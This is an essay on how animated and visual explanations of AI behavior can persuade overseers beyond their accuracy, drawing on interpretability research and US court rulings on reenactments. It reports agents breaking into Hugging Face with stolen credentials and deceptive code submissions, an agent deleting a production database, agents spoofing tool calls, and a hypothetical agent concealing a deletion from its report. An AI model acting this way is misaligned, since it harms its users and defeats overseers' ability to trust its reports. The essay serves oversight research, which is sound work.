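# How AI-generated visual explanations can persuade beyond their accuracy

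## Visual explanations of AI behavior and the people who judge by them

A visual explanation of an AI system is a picture, chart, animation or video meant to show what the system did or why. Engineers first made such explanations to find faults in their own models. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) note in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* that managers and auditors now use them too, to oversee systems and to justify automated recommendations.

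An overseer is a person who has to judge an AI system's behavior and can act on that judgment, such as an auditor, safety reviewer, board member, regulator, or judge. Overseers usually see someone's rendering of the behavior rather than the behavior itself, and a rendering can convince people more than the information in it warrants. Courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades with animated reenactments of crashes and shootings, and psychologists have tested such animations on mock jurors, who are research participants deciding a simulated case. Those rulings and experiments are a good starting point for studying how an animated account of an AI system's behavior might influence overseers.

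### How people make visual explanations

Heat maps are among the oldest kinds of visual explanation. For a model that labels chest X-rays, software computes how much the model's score for "pneumonia" would change if each pixel changed slightly, then marks the most influential pixels in red on an overlay. A cruder method covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. Both methods show where the score is sensitive to changes in the image, but not which feature there the model responds to, so a red patch over the lung could reflect a response to fluid, a rib, or a stray mark from the scanner.

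For models that work from a table of facts, such as a lender's, the usual picture is a bar chart of factors. One common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the predictions. The weights are the bars. Another method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It starts from the model's average prediction, adds the applicant's facts one at a time, and measures how far each one moves the prediction. Since the order matters, SHAP averages over all orders. If $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the facts in $S$ are known, the bar for fact $i$ is the average of $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. If the average score is 60 and this applicant's is 35, the bars have to add up to −25. They might be −20 for debt, −10 for income and +5 for years in the job.

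People often misread these charts, so Truss and colleagues tried adding a second model to help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, receives an image of the chart with some context and writes a plain-language explanation to go beside it. But Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that even when the chart is right, a model's prose about it may over-interpret, leave out or invent causes. The resulting explanation can have high plausibility, meaning it convinces people, but low fidelity, meaning it poorly matches what the system did and why.

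Heat maps and factor charts usually explain one output at a time, but an agent produces a long series of them. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools such as file editors and command lines until it finishes a task. The surrounding software logs each call and its result, and timelines and animated replays visualize that log.

Some visual explanations stay very close to the record of what the AI did. *Agent ATO* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026) describes a tool that saves the model's messages, commands, results and timestamps from a coding agent's run. A script treats each model response and the tool calls it triggers as one interaction. It tags each interaction by fixed rules (a file search counts as discovery, an edit as writing, a test run as execution) and draws the interactions in order, left to right, as small colored rectangles. Clicking on a rectangle opens the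 details from the log. Kawamoto and colleagues compared two runs in which the agent attempted similar repairs to the same bug. In one run, yellow test runs repeatedly followed the red edits, while the other had edits with no tests after them. Kawamoto and colleagues state that the tool does not aim to infer hidden intentions and that its timeline does not represent elapsed time. They have not yet checked how accurate the tags are.

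Other tools display more than the record of an agent's actions. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a long research run as a tree of directions that the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, and attaches the rationales for those choices. Unlike a record of the commands that ran, a rationale is an account of why they ran. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes one check on such accounts, using software that turns logs into written narratives. Human annotators rebuilt the structure of 32 runs directly from the logs, and the researchers then measured how much of the human version the software had recovered.

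Coding companies have also begun to let agents record their own screens. Google's platform Antigravity has its agents produce screenshots and browser recordings under the heading "Verify with Artifacts, not logs", and Google (2025) promises that users can verify an agent's logic "at a glance". In February 2026, Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* announced agents that attach videos, screenshots and logs to their finished code. Cursor told users they could validate the work this way "before diving into the diff", the line-by-line list of changes. A genuine screen recording shows what was on the screen, but the agent under review makes the recording and can easily leave out features that don't work.

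A generated video can contain no recording. *Generate your own Cinematic Video Overviews in NotebookLM* (Aykroyd, 2026) introduced a Google feature that turns a user's documents into an animated film. Gemini, one of the models involved, acts as "creative director" and makes "hundreds of structural and stylistic decisions" about narrative, style and format. The product has since been renamed, and Google's help page, *Generate Video Overviews in Gemini Notebook*, warns that the voices and visuals "may contain inaccuracies". Google offers the feature for learning, but a company could turn an incident log into a film of the incident in the same way.

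### Why overseers cannot read everything

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the material at about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. If each were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 22 years to read them all.

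The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability METR rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check properly. One agent missed a large amount of data while helping to make an early draft of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another summarized a run in which an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocuous description, but the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

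The published report opens with a diagram of an agent finding the others' secret message board and joining the attack. The three thoughts it quotes come from three different agents. The caption discloses this and calls the sequence typical. A reader who skips the caption will take the quotes for a single agent's train of thought.

These were specialists with unusual access. A director who has an hour before a board meeting is much worse placed, and will rely on whatever picture is on the screen. That can be sensible, because time spent studying an agent's log reduces the time saved by delegating the task, as Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentGUI*. Their interface shows each agent at a desk in a pixel-art office, with detailed records a few clicks away. With it, eight people answered questions about agent runs in 90 seconds on average, compared with 145 seconds with an ordinary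 dashboard, and got 93% right instead of 80%. The group was small, and most questions were about facts people could look up, such as how the agent spent its time or which files it produced. The results are decent evidence that a good display helps people find facts, but they don't establish whether it helps people correctly understand why an agent acted.

### A deleted database

Suppose a company's software agent deletes a customer database. The agent's log lists 40 actions. A review board has to decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the agent, and the company shows the board a 90-second generated animation. In it, a small robot is typing at a desk when a red warning lights up. The robot turns its head and "notices" the warning, hesitates, and "chooses" to ignore it, and then the database goes dark.

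Suppose also that two of the 40 entries matter most. Action 37 is a command whose logged output includes a warning that the target is the live database. Action 38 deletes that database.

| On the screen | In the log | What the animation adds |
|---|---|---|
| A red warning lights up | A warning line within the output of action 37 | Color, size and isolation from the surrounding text |
| The robot notices it | No entry | A claim that the warning affected the model's processing |
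| The robot hesitates | At most, two timestamps | A claim that the interval was deliberation |
| The robot chooses to ignore the warning | Action 38, the deletion command | A claim that the model considered stopping and rejected it |

The two entries could have come about in several ways. The software around the model may have cut the output short, so that the warning was logged but never reached the model. The warning may have reached the model without affecting what it produced next. Or the model may have taken the warning to refer to a test copy. The board's remedy depends on which of these happened. Truncated output calls for a software repair, and confusion between copies calls for tighter permissions. The animation shows only an agent that registers warnings and overrides them, and such an agent perhaps shouldn't be running at all.

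Some logs also contain text in which the model reasons before it acts. If that text mentioned the warning, it would give "notices" some support, but it would not settle the question. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model has no access to the internal process that generates its outputs, so its stated reasons may not match its actual ones. The record of actions can also be wrong. In small tests, METR found that agents had spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, substituting a different command for the one they appeared to run. The hypothetical log is accurate, so the board's task is easier than it might be in practice.

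A real case came close to this one. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a Cursor agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software firm, with a single call to its cloud provider. The company's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reprints the answer, which includes the sentence fragment "I decided to do it on my own". Crane called it a "written confession", and headlines took up the theme. (Crane later reported that the company had recovered the data.)

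The deletion and the confession are different kinds of evidence. The model generated the confession afterwards, in reply to a question. The confession might be accurate, but an animator who worked from it would have a script that already included a motive. The animator would also have to choose a pace. The deletion took nine seconds, a tenth of the length of the board's film, so a slow turn of the head would have no basis in the event.

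### Judge, jury and opposing parties

American courts have procedures for exhibits like this. In a jury trial, the judge decides what the jurors may see and hear. As part of that decision, the judge rules on whether a reenactment only illustrates a witness's account (an animation) or calculates a result of its own (a simulation). The jurors decide what happened and whom to believe. Each side may object to the other's evidence, question the witness who presents it, and respond with its own evidence. In a trial without a jury, the judge also decides the facts.

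A courtroom reenactment is made much like the board's film. For *Criminator*, Pooryousef, Flight and colleagues (2026) built a virtual-reality tool for animating crime scenes with the help of forensic experts in Australia. They describe a reenactment as a demonstration of presumed events, which can fill the gaps between moments established by physical evidence. A still diagram can leave such a gap blank, but an animation has to show how a figure got from one point to the next, and the viewer cannot see where the evidence stops. Pooryousef and colleagues acknowledge that their animations do not distinguish certain parts from uncertain ones, yet one untrained participant felt that the interpretation was "closer to the truth". A participant with criminology training doubted that such animations would often be admissible, since there is rarely proof of the exact movements they show.

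Much of what is missing from the record of a crime scene is physical, such as where a person stood or which way an arm moved, and measurements and the laws of motion can rule out some versions. A software agent's log already contains its outward actions, all 40 of them in the hypothetical case. The log doesn't show what happened inside the model between the warning and the deletion, and the animation fills that gap with attention and choice. Pooryousef and colleagues say that their tool is for demonstrating presumed events, "not for determining intent or motive", but the board's film depicts a motive.

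The review board also has no procedure for answering one animation with another. Pooryousef and colleagues wanted a tool simple enough for lay people partly so that other parties to a case could respond to a hypothetical animation with their own. At the review board, the company commissions the animation and decides who sees it. Nobody is assigned to object to it or to make an alternative version in which the warning never reached the model.

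## What it means to persuade beyond accuracy

The board's film would look just as convincing if the warning had never reached the model. Researchers who study AI explanations therefore distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems, from fidelity (often called faithfulness), which is how closely it matches what the system did and what caused it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation can have either one without the other.

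Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) found a clear case of plausibility without fidelity in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed people hard science and math problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Some participants also saw that reasoning, while others saw an argument for the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. V3 had no part in producing the answer, yet 83% of responses rated its arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI reached the answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning.

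Heat maps can have the opposite fault. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares two kinds of map for a model that recognizes hand signs. One kind fits tightly around the fingers, and the other spreads over the whole hand and a little beyond. The broader maps had higher fidelity, although the tight ones look like the better explanation. When the researchers showed the model only the areas the tight maps marked, its confidence fell by 97.4% on average, because it had been using the surroundings too.

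Plausibility also depends on the audience. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a medical explanation full of technical terms may convince a layperson, while a doctor may recognize it as flawed. Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge fidelity by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat fidelity as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so an overseer needs to know whether a particular explanation is faithful enough for the decision at hand.

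### Events, causes and impressions

Three questions help in judging the fidelity of an animation or video. Did the events shown happen? Are the causes or motives shown the real ones? Do the speed, viewpoint, colors and omissions leave a true impression?

An overseer can usually check the events against a log. The board's film gets the events right, since a warning did appear and the agent did delete the database.

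Causes are much harder to establish, because several accounts can fit the same log. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that incompatible explanations often fit a model's behavior equally well, and treats this as the deepest problem in explaining neural networks. The deleted database is a simple example, since its log fits several accounts of what happened to the warning.

An explanation can be exact about what happened and still mislead people about why. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe such a case in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. Some text classifiers work in two stages. A selector highlights a few words of a text, such as a movie review, and a predictor sees only those words and decides whether the review is positive. Researchers had generally accepted the highlights as faithful because they are exactly what the predictor received.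 A person who sees them will assume that the predictor based its decision on the meaning of the words. But the selector could have already determined the answer and encoded it in the pattern of highlighting, for instance by marking words near the start for "positive" and near the end for "negative". To see whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another model to predict the decision from the positions of the highlights alone. For one classifier, it was right on 69% of movie reviews, where chance would give 50%. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor used the pattern, but nothing in the two-stage design prevents it.

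A film can also get the events and causes right and still leave a false impression. It can stretch a one-second gap between two logged events into a five-second pause. A camera behind the robot's shoulder can put the warning in the middle of the screen, when it was one line among hundreds in the log. Or the film may show the one warning the agent didn't act on and leave out a dozen that it did. No frame of such a film contradicts the log, but the board would still get the wrong idea of how the agent usually behaves.

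### How researchers test fidelity

Nobody can look up a model's true reasons, so researchers test an explanation's fidelity to them indirectly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary with the task and the model.

One approach is to change the input. A deletion test covers the regions of an image one at a time, starting with those the heat map ranks highest, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the map has identified the regions the model relies on, confidence should drop quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the top-ranked regions first. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran both tests on a model that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free, and found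 that the results depended heavily on how they removed a region. They scored each map by the area under its confidence curve, where a lower score in the deletion test is better. When they painted regions black, Grad-CAM, a common kind of heat map, scored 0.347, barely better than the 0.355 for removing regions in random order. When they instead blocked the model from using the regions in its calculations, the gap was much wider, at 0.336 and 0.512. Black squares probably disrupt the model's output wherever they fall, because they look like nothing in its training data. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) gives a similar warning about all tests that feed a model altered images.

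Language models are harder to test this way. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may still predict a sentiment after someone removes every word that expresses one. A missing comma can change its answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A more accurate model also does not necessarily give more faithful reasons. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether an image is persuasive and explain why. Among other tests, they checked whether changing the visual evidence a model cited would change its judgment. Training made the judgments more accurate, but it did not make the reasons more faithful on every test.

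The board could still learn something from reruns. Engineers could restore a copy of the system to its state after action 37, then let the agent continue 100 times with the warning in its input and 100 times without. If the agent deleted the database 80 times in each set, the warning made no detectable difference, and the film's depiction of the robot noticing it would have no support. If it deleted the database 30 times with the warning and 80 times without, the model does respond to such warnings, but the board still would not know whether the model had overridden the warning or misread it in the original run.

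The other approach is to change the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers and redrew their saliency maps, a type of heat map. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map of what the model learned ought to change. Maps from Grad-CAM and from the gradient, a plain sensitivity calculation, changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values and gives a cleaner picture, stayed the same. The researchers also trained models on randomly shuffled labels, and Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

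Color mattered in these tests too. With some other methods, a bird remained recognizable in the map after the researchers randomized several blocks of the network, but those maps showed only how strongly each pixel counted. When the researchers tracked whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, the correlation with the original map vanished almost as soon as they began randomizing.

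Later researchers kept the principle but found faults in the test. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attributed some of the failures to the choice of images. If a picture contains a single centered object, maps of a trained and an untrained model may both highlight it. They made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a model for which only the espresso mattered. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, marking the espresso for the trained model and both objects for models without that training. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that pure noise does very well on the 2018 test because two noisy maps don't resemble each other. They also found that Guided Backpropagation beat the plain gradient when they covered parts of the image,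 and warned against choosing methods by randomization tests alone. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two changes to the test. One averages out the noise, and the other measures how much more complex the maps become once the whole model is random.

The 2018 results don't establish that Guided Backpropagation is useless. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a map is faithful, and Yona and Greenfeld suspect that a carefully designed version of the test is too easy to pass to tell good methods apart. But a network that has learned nothing can produce a convincing heat map, and none of the criticism challenges that finding, which matters most for overseers.

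The same is true of some newer methods for language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate "features", which another model then describes in words. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that descriptions of features from randomized models often scored about as well as those from trained ones. The scores did not reflect that the random models' features mostly tracked single words or pieces of words, while the trained models' features became more abstract in later layers. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 known features in artificial data so that they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. In the more realistic of their two setups, three of four autoencoder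 designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It recommends routinely using a randomized network as a control. An overseer could ask for a similar control with a film, in which the filmmaker or video generator receives a log altered to show that the warning never reached the model. If the new film still showed a robot noticing the warning, that detail would have come from the filmmaker or generator rather than the log.

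### Two ways to measure the excess

Persuasion beyond accuracy is the part of a change in belief that comes from an explanation's form rather than its information. One way to measure it is to compare what a person believes with what the evidence warrants.

Suppose the agent's final report to its user left out the deletion, and the board wants to know whether this was deliberate concealment. From experience with similar agents, the board starts at a probability of 20%. Suppose also that an agent that was concealing a deletion would leave it out of the report 90% of the time. An agent that wasn't would leave it out 30% of the time, perhaps because its reports list only completed tasks. The evidence is then three times as likely under concealment as without it, which is to say that it has a likelihood ratio of 3. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by that ratio:

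$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times 3 = 0.75, \qquad \frac{0.75}{1 + 0.75} \approx 43\%$$

A board member watches an animation of the agent writing its report and then estimates the probability at 70%. That is odds of 2.33, about 9.3 times the starting odds of 0.25. The board member has treated the evidence as roughly three times as strong as it is, so the estimate is 27 percentage points too high.

The animation may not account for all 27 points, since people misjudge written evidence too. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs a second group that reads the same information as text. If the readers reach 55%, 12 points come from misjudging the evidence and 15 from the animation.

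This measure suits experiments better than real boards, because an experimenter can build a case in which the ratio is 3. A board would have to guess the 90% and the 30%, and a member who reached 70% could reply that the right ratio was 9.

The other measure requires a set of explanations whose accuracy the researcher already knows, but no probabilities. Suppose viewers judge 50 accurate and 50 inaccurate explanations. They decide correctly when they accept an accurate explanation or reject an inaccurate one. The table gives invented results for text and three possible videos.

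| Format | Accurate ones accepted | Inaccurate ones accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 35 | 15 | 50 | 70 |
| Video | 45 | 25 | 70 | 70 |
| A more informative video | 50 | 20 | 70 | 80 |
| A more misleading video | 40 | 30 | 70 | 60 |

With the ordinary video, acceptances rise from 50 to 70 and correct decisions stay at 70. Viewers accept ten additional accurate explanations and ten additional inaccurate ones, so false acceptances rise from 15 to 25. Most of the change comes from viewers being more willing to accept any explanation, accurate or not. An overseer who loses more by accepting an inaccurate explanation than by rejecting an accurate one would be better off with the text.

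Each of the three videos gets 70 acceptances, so a survey that measured only how much people trusted them would show no difference. A rise in trust therefore does not by itself prove improper persuasion. The extra trust in the more informative video is justified, but researchers can discover this only by including some explanations that people should reject.

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, half the AI's answers were wrong, and each of the 25 people in a group judged eight answers. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. People who also saw a one-sided argument for the answer accepted 74.0% of the right ones and 58.0% of the wrong ones, and overall accuracy was 58.3%, up from 53.8%. Palod and colleagues call such arguments "persuasive but not informative", which seems too strong. Acceptance rose much more for right answers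 than for wrong ones, and with about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, the increase from 54.2% to 58.0% amounts to about four judgments. People who saw arguments both for and against the answer did better still, accepting 67.7% of the right answers and 46.9% of the wrong ones.

The experiment also shows that findings about false trust, the acceptance of a wrong AI output or explanation, depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Palod and colleagues measure the share of accepted answers that are wrong. One-sided arguments lowered that share from 47.3% to 43.9%, even though people accepted slightly more of the wrong answers, because they accepted many more of the right ones. For an overseer whose job is to stop faulty systems, the number of wrong answers accepted usually matters more than their share.

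An explanation can help users make more correct decisions even if it lacks fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, but the highlights don't reflect how the system reached its answers.

### Better understanding, irrelevant truths and weak text

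A picture may persuade people more because they understand it better. The pixel-art display that Zhao and colleagues tested, for example, helped people answer factual questions about agent runs correctly. If viewers of an animation see at once that the agent wrote its report after the deletion, and readers of a text miss this, the viewers have good reason to be more suspicious.

Better understanding should make people more discerning as well as more convinced. If an inaccurate explanation contains a contradiction, viewers who understand it better should reject it more often, so a rise in false acceptances is evidence against the idea that comprehension alone explains the persuasion. This test only works if a careful reader could catch the flaws, because understanding a false but consistent explanation doesn't make it easier to reject.

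Researchers can also try to equalize understanding by quizzing both groups on the facts and letting the readers go back to the text until they get everything right. If the viewers' belief is still higher, better comprehension of those facts doesn't explain the gap. Comparing only the people in each group who happened to do well on the quiz would be riskier, since those who can master a dense log may be more skeptical to begin with.

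Sometimes the text persuades too little. Suppose that in the concealment case, readers of a dull report reach only 30%, while viewers of the animation reach 43%, the level the evidence warrants. The animation has raised belief by 13 points, but none of that is excess. A researcher can use a text group to find out whether the format made a difference, but not to determine what the right belief is.

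An accurate picture can also persuade too much. Suppose the film opens with genuine footage of customers locked out of their accounts. The footage shows how serious the deletion was, but it isn't evidence about whether the agent concealed it. Its likelihood ratio for concealment is therefore 1, and the probability of concealment should stay at 20%. If viewers move to 30%, the entire ten-point increase is persuasion beyond accuracy. Courts worry about a similar effect, which they call unfair prejudice. True but irrelevant facts in a chart of a model's reasons could also have this effect.

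Films like the board's are harder to assess because they add claims as well as style. Suppose the robot glances over its shoulder while it writes the report. Viewers who take the glance as fact have a reason to suspect concealment, and they may be reasoning well from false information. To separate the effect of the claim from that of the medium, a researcher would need another group to read a text saying that the agent checked whether anyone was watching. If readers of the plain text reach 43%, readers of the text with the false claim reach 60%, and viewers of the film reach 70%, then the false claim accounts for 17 points and the film for the other 10. Cutting the glance would remove the 17 points, but the other 10 might well remain.

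## When courts allow animated reenactments

An American judge deciding whether jurors could watch the board's film would first determine where its conclusions came from. A simulation, whose result a computer has calculated, faces a harder test than an animation that only illustrates a witness's account, even though the two may look the same on screen.

### Animations and simulations

Suppose a car skids 50 meters to a stop on a road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. An expert can estimate its speed $v$ from the length of the skid $d$, the friction between the tires and the road $\mu$, and the acceleration due to gravity $g$:

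$$v = \sqrt{2 \mu g d}$$

An expert's estimate of a car's speed can depend on the friction value used. A value of 0.7 might give about 59 miles per hour, while 0.5 gives about 50, which is within the speed limit. If the expert works out the speed and then has an artist draw a car moving at 59 miles per hour, the film is an animation. If the expert instead enters measurements of the scene into a program that computes the car's speed and path, a film of the output is a simulation. A lawyer can question the expert about every assumption behind the animation, but the simulation also depends on formulas inside the program, which the expert may never have seen.

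In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Michael Serge* (2006), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court pointed out that nobody can testify to a simulation's result from personal knowledge, and that the result is not any person's opinion. Bourn and Webster (2020) make the same point in *The Use of Computer-Generated Animations and Simulations at Trial*, writing that "the computer itself is the expert".

A simulation has to pass the tests for expert evidence. In federal courts the main test is Rule 702, which the District of Utah applied in *Jensen v. Crete Carrier* (2025). The party offering the expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jurors, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that the methods behind it are reliable, and that the expert applied them reliably. To judge reliability, courts use factors from the US Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*. They consider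 whether the theory can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, and whether other experts generally accept it. Some states, including Pennsylvania, use the older *Frye* test, which requires general acceptance in the relevant scientific field. A proposed federal Rule 707 would cover machine-generated evidence that no expert presents.

These tests are mainly about method. In *Jensen*, a case about a bicycle and a truck, the trucking company objected that the simulations assumed the wrong truck weight. The judge questioned the expert without the jury present, found the method reliable, and left the dispute over the truck's weight for cross-examination. In the skidding example, a judge could reasonably let one expert testify to 0.7 and another to 0.5.

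An animation does not have to pass *Daubert* or *Frye*, but the expert opinion it illustrates does, as the Pennsylvania Supreme Court made explicit in *Serge*. The judge therefore examines only the expert's reasoning when the film is an animation, but also examines the program's calculations when it is a simulation.

### The judge's questions in *Serge*

Michael Serge, a former police detective, shot and killed his wife in January 2001. He said she had attacked him with a knife. Prosecutors said he had moved her body and placed the knife near it to fake self-defense. At his trial they played a 15-second animation in which one bullet hits her in the lower back and another goes through her heart as she kneels. The jury convicted Serge of first-degree murder, and he appealed, arguing that the judge should have excluded the animation.

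A judge first asks whether an exhibit is relevant, meaning that it has any tendency to make a fact that matters in the case more or less probable. The animation easily met this low standard because the couple's locations and positions and the order of the shots all bore on self-defense.

The party offering an exhibit must next authenticate it by producing evidence that it is what the party claims. The prosecutors claimed only that their film showed the opinions of two experts, a pathologist and a state trooper who had reconstructed the scene. The animator testified that he had worked from those opinions and police measurements, and had revised his drafts until they matched the experts' views.

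Part of authentication is whether the film is a fair and accurate depiction. Serge objected to his wife's kneeling position, his own combat-style crouch and his two-handed grip on the gun, among other details. A scrape the pathologist had found on her cheek supported the kneeling position, because it was consistent with a fall onto her glasses from 18 to 24 inches up. Other details had less support, and the court acknowledged that some, such as the exact position of each body part, were arbitrary choices made without data. It was satisfied because Serge's lawyer had been able to expose those choices on cross-examination.

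Finally, the judge weighs the exhibit's probative value, or how much it helps to prove or disprove a disputed fact, against the dangers of unfair prejudice and of confusing or misleading the jury. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it tends to lead to a decision on an improper basis, such as emotion. Under Federal Rule 403, a judge may exclude evidence only if these dangers substantially outweigh its probative value. Pennsylvania's version omits the word "substantially", which makes exclusion somewhat easier there.

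The Pennsylvania Supreme Court found little unfair prejudice in the *Serge* film because it had no sound, facial expressions, lifelike movement or blood, and no transitions between scenes that might suggest a story. The trial judge also gave a limiting instruction, which tells jurors the only purpose for which they may use an item of evidence. Before the film played, and again before deliberations, the judge told them that it illustrated the prosecution's version of events and was not proof of it. Bourn and Webster report that judges nearly always give such an instruction when a party asks for one, though it takes experiments to test whether jurors can follow it.

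The court added that the test does not consider how potent evidence is, so making an expert more persuasive is no reason to exclude an animation. Persuasion beyond accuracy is therefore not an objection in itself, at least in Pennsylvania. The opponent has to show that the extra persuasion comes from something improper or will confuse or mislead the jury. An exhibit could easily raise jurors' confidence ten points more than is warranted without anyone being able to show how.

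### A $10,000 defense

The animation had cost between $10,000 and $20,000. The state was paying for Serge's defense, and he told the court that his entire fund was $10,000. He argued that prosecutors should not be able to show an animation that a poor defendant cannot afford to answer.

Serge had raised the difference in resources too late for it to affect his appeal, so the justices' comments on it did not bind later courts, but they disagreed sharply. The majority wrote that the state has no obligation to buy a defendant a rival animation, but that a trial judge could consider the difference in resources and exclude the prosecution's film if the defendant's inability to respond made it too prejudicial. Chief Justice Cappy thought that in many cases the judge would need to give the defense money for its own animation. Justice Castille doubted that the film was worth making, since testimony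 and diagrams would have given the jury an equivalent picture, and suggested that it might be wisest to exclude such films whenever the defense could not produce an equivalent. Justice Eakin called the whole discussion dangerous. "Relevance, not money, is what makes something admissible," Eakin wrote, adding that a defendant who needs an expensive exhibit can ask the court to fund it.

Eakin is right that a drawing of a bullet's path is equally accurate whether the defendant is rich or poor. But the court excused the arbitrary details in this film because the defense could expose them, and finding them may take an expert. A defendant who can't pay for one loses the protection that made the film acceptable. The harm in Serge's own trial was probably small. His lawyer questioned the animator closely, and even Castille considered the film "essentially benign".

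The majority expected the problem to shrink as animation became cheaper, and a consumer product such as Google's can now turn a set of documents into a film. But cheaper production does not give outsiders access to the records. To make a film worth showing, an opponent of the company in the database case would need the agent's log and probably a copy of the system.

### Accurate to the expert's opinion

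The California Supreme Court further considered the accuracy of animations in *People v. Duenas* (2012). Enrique Duenas had shot and killed a sheriff's deputy who tried to stop him on his bicycle. To prove premeditation, prosecutors showed the jury a four-minute animation of the shots, made up mostly of still images. The viewpoint moved around generic figures, red lines marked the paths of the bullets, and autopsy photographs appeared between scenes. The animation illustrated the opinions of Carley Ward, an expert in the biomechanics of injury, and her son Parris Ward, who created it.

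Duenas argued that the film was speculative because it placed the gunman where police had found shell casings. Casings bounce, he said, and officers or paramedics trying to save the deputy might have kicked them. The California Supreme Court replied that he was disputing the experts' conclusions, not the film. It held that the test for an animation of expert testimony is whether it accurately represents the expert's opinion, not whether it represents the crime "with indisputable accuracy."

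The test in *Duenas* is weak because it covers only whether an animation matches the expert's opinion, not whether that opinion matches what happened. If the skid expert wrongly takes the friction to be 0.7 and so calculates a speed of 59 miles per hour, an animation showing the car at that speed is accurate in the court's sense, even if the jury is watching a driver speed who actually kept to the limit.

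Opponents can challenge the expert opinion behind an animation separately, so *Game changer*, an article in Plaintiff Magazine, which is written for trial lawyers, overstates the ruling when it says the only foundation an animation needs is that it reflects an expert's opinion. The California Supreme Court noted that Duenas had not challenged the admissibility of Carley Ward's opinion. The First District Appellate Project's *Appellate Claims Related to Expert Testimony* (2026) lists what California judges review before they let an expert testify, including the expert's qualifications, the type of material behind the opinion and the reasons for it. The California Supreme Court also distinguished *Dunkle v. State*, a 2006 Oklahoma case in which the trial judge had admitted four animations. The appeals court there ruled this a prejudicial error because the evidence did not adequately support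 the expert's conclusions and the judge had not told the jury how to treat the films.

In *People v. Caro* (2019), the California Supreme Court required that an animation accurately depict an expert's opinion and also that the opinion "fairly represent the evidence". In *Corona v. City of Riverside* (2019), the California Court of Appeal quoted this requirement and upheld a judge's decision to exclude animations, even though the expert believed that they accurately represented his opinions.

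These checks exclude opinions with little support. They can't ensure that an opinion is right, and two opposing opinions may both pass, so two animations can each match an expert's opinion perfectly and still contradict each other about the event. In *People v. Hood* (California Court of Appeal, 1997), the prosecution and the defense each showed animations, and the trial judge reminded jurors that each side's videos contained things that were "not exactly accurate".

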